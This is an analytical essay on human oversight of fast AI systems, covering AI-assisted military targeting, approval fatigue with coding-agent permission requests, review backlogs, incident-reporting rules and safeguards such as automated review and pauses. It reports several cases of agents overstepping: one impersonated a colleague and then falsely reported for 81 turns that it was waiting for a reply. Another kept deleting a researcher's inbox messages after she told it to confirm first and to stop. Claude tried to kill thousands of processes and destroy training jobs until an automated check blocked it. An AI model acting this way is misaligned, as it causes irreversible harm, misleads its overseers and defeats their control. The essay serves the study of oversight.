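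Armies also made terrible mistakes before they used AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had identified the wrong building and their databases still gave the embassy's old address. The New York Times obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the American air war in the Middle East since 2014. The assessments describe deeply flawed intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting. In one case, the target of a strike turned out to be a child.

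Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error at Minab, since an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. AI does seem able to catch such an error if someone asks it to check. But Maven was available that day and the school was still hit, so the argument doesn't show that the AI in use made strikes safer.

The little evidence on Maven's record is discouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the system had reduced it. But the US had also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, the year the project began, so the increase may have had other causes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell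 below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. AI has improved greatly since then, and recognising objects in images is only one part of choosing a target.

### Approval as a formality

Critics accept that a person approves each strike but doubt that the approval means much. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, who warned that automation bias could make approval "a mere formality." Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

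Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, shares part of this concern. He told Albergotti that officers might rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career that had declined over two decades, and said he could barely find people to do it in 2017. If he is right, the shortage of skilled reviewers began before AI increased their workload.

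AI can increase the number of mistaken strikes even if it makes targeting more accurate. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a military without AI strikes 2,000 targets and chooses 0.5% of them by mistake, which makes 10 errors. If AI halves the error rate but lets the military strike 13,000 targets, it will make about 33 errors. Lawfare likewise warns that AI can multiply the effects of bad data. But some of the extra strikes may destroy weapons that would have killed people, so a full comparison would also have to count the lives saved.

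The two sides may disagree less about who should order a strike than about what that person must know. A commander can reasonably rely on staff to check a target, but only if someone in the chain of command has looked at recent, independent evidence. At Minab, several people reviewed the site without correcting the record. The report on the Chinese ship passed through the usual channels until someone examined its sources.

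Critics have little direct evidence about how officers reviewed targets in Iran. Experiments on AI advice show that hurried people often follow bad recommendations, but the participants were mostly volunteers solving puzzles, without lawyers or colleagues to check their work. The military could answer much of the criticism by publishing how long reviews took and how many proposed targets officers rejected. But a low rejection rate could mean either that the lists were good or that the reviewers were careless.

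### The missing error rate

No one can calculate from public evidence how often AI-assisted targeting goes wrong. Dividing the one well-documented mistake, at Minab, by 13,000 targets gives 0.008%, but this assumes there were no other mistakes. If there were 130 mistakes, the rate would be 1%. The White House said all the targets were legitimate, while news organisations reported damage to civilian facilities.

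The total of 13,000 is also an uncertain denominator because it doesn't separate the targets Maven proposed from those on lists that people had compiled. It excludes targets that officers rejected and near misses such as the Chinese ship. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as an error. Mistaking a school for a base is clearly one, but a strike on a real base that kills more civilians than planners expected is a different kind of failure.

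To calculate a useful rate, investigators would need a record for every proposed target, showing:

- whether a person or the software proposed it, and what evidence supported it
- the date of the newest image or report, and whether anyone checked it against an independent source
- who reviewed it, for how long, and why they approved or rejected it
- what the strike hit and whom it killed

They would need the same records for strikes planned without Maven, matched for type of target and time available. Otherwise, a comparison might only show that fixed buildings are easier to identify than moving vehicles.

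The military already investigates some of its strikes, and the Pentagon counts 1,300 assessments, but this kind of assessment begins with a report of civilian casualties, so deaths that nobody reports are left out. Investigating a random sample of strikes would avoid this gap without requiring a study of all 13,000. If investigators thoroughly examined 300 randomly chosen strikes and found no mistaken targets, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. A 1% error rate would still mean about 130 mistaken strikes in the first 38 days of the war.

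## People supervising fast AI systems

Officers who review strikes planned with AI work through a list, and nobody fires until someone gives the order. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with tools such as email, a web browser or a computer's command line, often take new actions while their supervisor is still reading about earlier ones. A single coding task can involve hundreds of commands. The record of each command reaches the supervisor almost at once, so delayed information is rarely the problem, but the supervisor runs out of time to read and think.

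### The supervision loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that plans a step, acts, observes the result and starts again. Supervision adds a second loop around the first. The agent acts or asks to act, software logs or flags the action, a person or another AI reads the record, and someone decides whether the action is acceptable. If it isn't, the software stops or undoes it.

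The effect of slow supervision depends heavily on whether review comes before or after the agent acts. Waiting for approval delays the work, but the action does no harm in the meantime. If the agent acts first, the damage may be impossible to undo by the time the supervisor reviews it.

The loop can also break after the information has arrived. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the next 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done.

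Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents catch their mistakes. In most of these runs, the evidence was already there, so delivering it sooner would not have helped.

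### Queue arithmetic

Suppose a reviewer receives 20 requests an hour and needs two minutes to read each, which takes 40 minutes of every hour. If the company runs more agents and the number rises to 80 an hour, the reviewer has 45 seconds for each. A reviewer who still takes two minutes can read only 30 of the 80, and the other 50 must wait or go ahead unread. If they wait, 400 requests will have piled up after eight hours, which is more than 13 hours of work.

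Waits become long well before the reviewer is fully occupied, because requests come in bursts. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly two minutes to review, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the requests fill.

| Requests per hour | Share of reviewer's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 2 minutes |
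| 25 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 14 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 29 minutes |
| 30 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 20 requests an hour to 28 adds 40% to the work but makes the wait seven times as long. Faster alerts don't help when the reviewer is already busy, just as faster blood tests did little for patients whose doctors were busy. Compressing each review to 45 seconds does clear the queue, but the reviewer may then be reading the requests too quickly for the review to be useful.

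### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of its own coding agent, users who keep getting these requests read them less carefully as time goes on, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

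The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers on their own projects. Anthropic was also preparing to replace most of these requests with an automated check, which gave it an interest in the result. The decline during a session fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

People who review finished code seem to change in a similar way. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. They approved 30% of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 37% in the later half. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, as we would expect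 if work was arriving faster than people could read it.

The agents also improved during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. Approvals of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code needs fewer comments, so this doesn't show whether the reviewers had become careless or had rightly learned to trust the agents.

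Some developers check an agent's code closely but not its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code it delivers, so reviewing the code is no substitute for reviewing the actions. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than others, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests.

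Most of the developers said that agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI wears down the skills and attention that supervision requires, and they quote people who describe the work as "stultifying" and as babysitting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

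In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including confirmed accidents, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet done harm. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. A few reports involved both. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains.

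These counts can't show how often approval fails, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a session in which nothing went wrong. But they do suggest that many users have stopped trying to review requests. Zhong and colleagues explain that without automatic approval, users can face hundreds of requests per session. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

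### Flaws that AI finds faster than people can fix them

AI can also speed up the information that the overseers themselves collect. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and companies access to its most capable models so that they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic reports some of these flaws to open-source projects, often run by volunteers, and tracks them in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the totals for 2 November:

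| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software, but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

These figures come from an analysis by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between 8 September and 2 November the number of flaws found rose by 11,813 and the number fixed rose by 15. That is about 215 new findings a day and one new fix every three or four days.

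The ledger understates how much has been fixed. VulnCheck counted 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in public security records, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed, and notes that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. Even if the true number of fixes were ten times the ledger's count, it would still be a small fraction of the flaws found.

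People have to check each finding before anyone can fix it. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. It now lets maintainers request scans and has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who asked, which moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports. Of the 34 published by early November, the project had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor, and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck.

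AI could help write the repairs, but these need checking too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models from earlier in 2026 repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without also changing how the software behaved. Newer models may do better, but a maintainer still has to check that each repair works.

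The backlog has led to few known attacks so far. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. But organisations have a reason to repair known flaws quickly, and hurried repairs can break systems. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a series of failures in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several US government agencies. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

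Only the outage at the National Security Agency has a reported link to flaws that AI helped to find. In October, authorities urged organisations to update PHP, a programming language that many websites use, after AI helped to uncover serious flaws in it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the agency, did "not come back up" after staff installed the updates. The agency said only that the network went down during scheduled maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI was not the cause.

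An organisation that tests an update for a week leaves itself open to attack for that week. A Google report cited by Grantham-Philips and colleagues describes how attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from a published update, so waiting may be more dangerous than it used to be. One compromise is to install the update on a few less important machines first. If they fail to restart, staff learn this within minutes and the rest of the organisation keeps working.

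### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Governments have also tried to get information about AI failures sooner. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary EU code of practice sets specific deadlines for the initial report.

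| Rules | Type of incident | Report due within |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious security breach, such as theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

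The time allowed starts when the developer discovers the incident or becomes aware of it, so it may never start if the evidence is in a log that nobody reads.

The rules require less of the people who receive the reports. In California, the 24-hour report goes to the police or another suitable authority, and the others go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review the developers' reports, but the law sets no deadline and does not require it to intervene. The EU code also sets no deadline for the European Commission's AI Office to respond. The AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, and the national authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days.

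Reports like these can help a regulator notice that several companies have had the same problem. But they come too late to stop an incident in progress, because an agent that acts once a second could take about 1.3 million actions in 15 days.

### Fewer requests

The simplest remedy for too many requests is to send fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested one way to do this with 113 people who were not software professionals. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused every action. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For a third group, an AI model reviewed the actions.

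The standing rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11. But people with rules blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for the AI review. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked. Having fewer requests did not make them more careful with the ones that remained. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

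An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, according to Anthropic. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger, but the difference suggests that they read plans more closely. Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, so plan approval works best when software also blocks actions outside the plan.

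### Better-explained requests

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that the most common type of approval request, a single line with the raw command, is also the least informative. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that explain more. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what the agent did earlier.

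Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They saw one of four versions of the request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
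| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. People decided about five seconds faster when told the consequence than when shown the full log, but the further drop in unsafe approvals could be due to chance.

The fullest explanation took about twice as long to read as the short description. If one request in 100 is unsafe and the median times are close to the averages, reading the fullest explanations for 100 requests takes 28 extra minutes and prevents about 0.3 unsafe approvals, or one for every hour and a half of extra reading. If only one request in 1,000 is unsafe, preventing one unsafe approval takes about 15 hours. That much extra reading is reasonable for protecting a production database but not for checking changes to a scratch file.

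Both experiments probably make reviewers look more vigilant than they are at work. Half the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were unwanted, so participants had frequent reminders to pay attention. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, and most approved it.

### Consequences and reversibility

A company can reserve its reviewers' time for actions that nobody could undo. In the reports Zhong and colleagues studied where the outcome was known, 31% of the losses were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were permanent. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request should show whether the user could reverse the action. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions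 were limited, visible or reversible.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that makes more actions reversible. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent therefore asks first only about actions such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes before they reached the real files. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual (99%) with fewer interruptions.

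This moves the review to the end of the session, when the user can see what changed. But a user who faces 500 changed files may accept them all without looking. It also works only for files, because nobody can hold a sent payment or email in a separate copy. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs.

### AI triage

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2025 agents could produce more code than people could thoroughly check. OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer AI review of an agent's requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which the agent works freely inside a restricted area of the computer and a separate agent reviews its requests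 to go beyond that area. If the reviewer refuses, the agent has to find a safer method or stop and ask the user, according to OpenAI's instructions for developers.

Sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, according to OpenAI. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests. As with human reviewers, the approval rate alone doesn't show how careful the review is.

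Anthropic's study compared paid testers directly with its automated check, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and was no less effective in longer sessions. The testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only six that it let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check.

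The commands in this study were clearly dangerous, and a subtler mistake might be harder for software to recognise. Anthropic's announcement also gives no figure for how many safe commands the check blocked. Anthropic separately analysed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

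AI triage can also encourage people to run more agents, and as with strikes planned with AI, the extra volume can cancel the gain in accuracy. The automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86%, so if the agents did eight times as much work, the check would miss about as many dangerous commands as the testers did at the original volume.

People can still check the AI reviewer by reading a random sample of the actions it approved. The time this takes doesn't depend on how fast the agents work. As with the strikes in Iran, checking 300 actions could show that the error rate is below about 1%. At two minutes each, that would take ten hours. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 actions and 100 hours. The people checking should form their own view before they see the AI's verdict, because experiments show that hurried people readily adopt AI advice.

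### More reviewers

An organisation can also hire more reviewers. At 80 requests an hour and two minutes each, three reviewers would be busy 89% of the time and four would be busy 67% of the time. But the number of agents can grow tenfold in a week, and if requests grew with it to 800 an hour, the organisation would need at least 27 reviewers. Anthropic had roughly 23,000 possible software flaws still to review in October. If each took an hour to check, the backlog would occupy about 13 people for a year, and the models would keep finding more.

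Two people checking every request would still miss most dangerous commands if each had the same 13.6% chance of refusing one as Anthropic's testers. If their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 25%. Two tired people looking at the same unclear request would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower.

More staff would help if the organisation used them to give each person fewer requests and more breaks. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend both rotation and training to recognise fatigue. Neither group tested whether rotation works, but it is worth trying because, in Anthropic's figures, testers were about three times as likely to refuse a dangerous command early in a session as after 50 requests.

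### When harm takes seconds

Some people object that slow oversight is useless when an agent can do serious harm in seconds. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm with her before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to. An earlier alert would have helped her little without a working way to stop the agent.

An automatic pause can limit the damage before anyone understands what is happening. Suppose an agent starts deleting ten files a second by mistake, and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice and stop it. The agent will have deleted 300 files. If software pauses the agent after 20 deletions, the loss is 20 files however long the supervisor takes to respond. The supervisor then has time to find the cause and decide whether to let the agent resume. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers for a similar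 reason.

Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups of processes and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. An automated check stopped the commands before they ran. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

Unnecessary pauses waste time. If a false alarm stops an overnight job at midnight and nobody looks at it until eight, the company loses eight hours of work. Some systems also can't stop safely. An agent defending a network during an attack, or controlling a cooling system, needs a safe way to continue without instructions, such as returning to its last approved settings.

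The objection is strongest for actions that do all their harm at once. A limit of 20 actions doesn't help if the first one publishes a customer database. Such an action has to wait for approval, and it doesn't matter to the customers whether the reviewer takes ten seconds or ten minutes. If the work can't wait that long, people can decide beforehand which data and tools the agent may use. An agent without access to the database can't publish it, however fast it works, and people can take a week to decide whether to grant that access.
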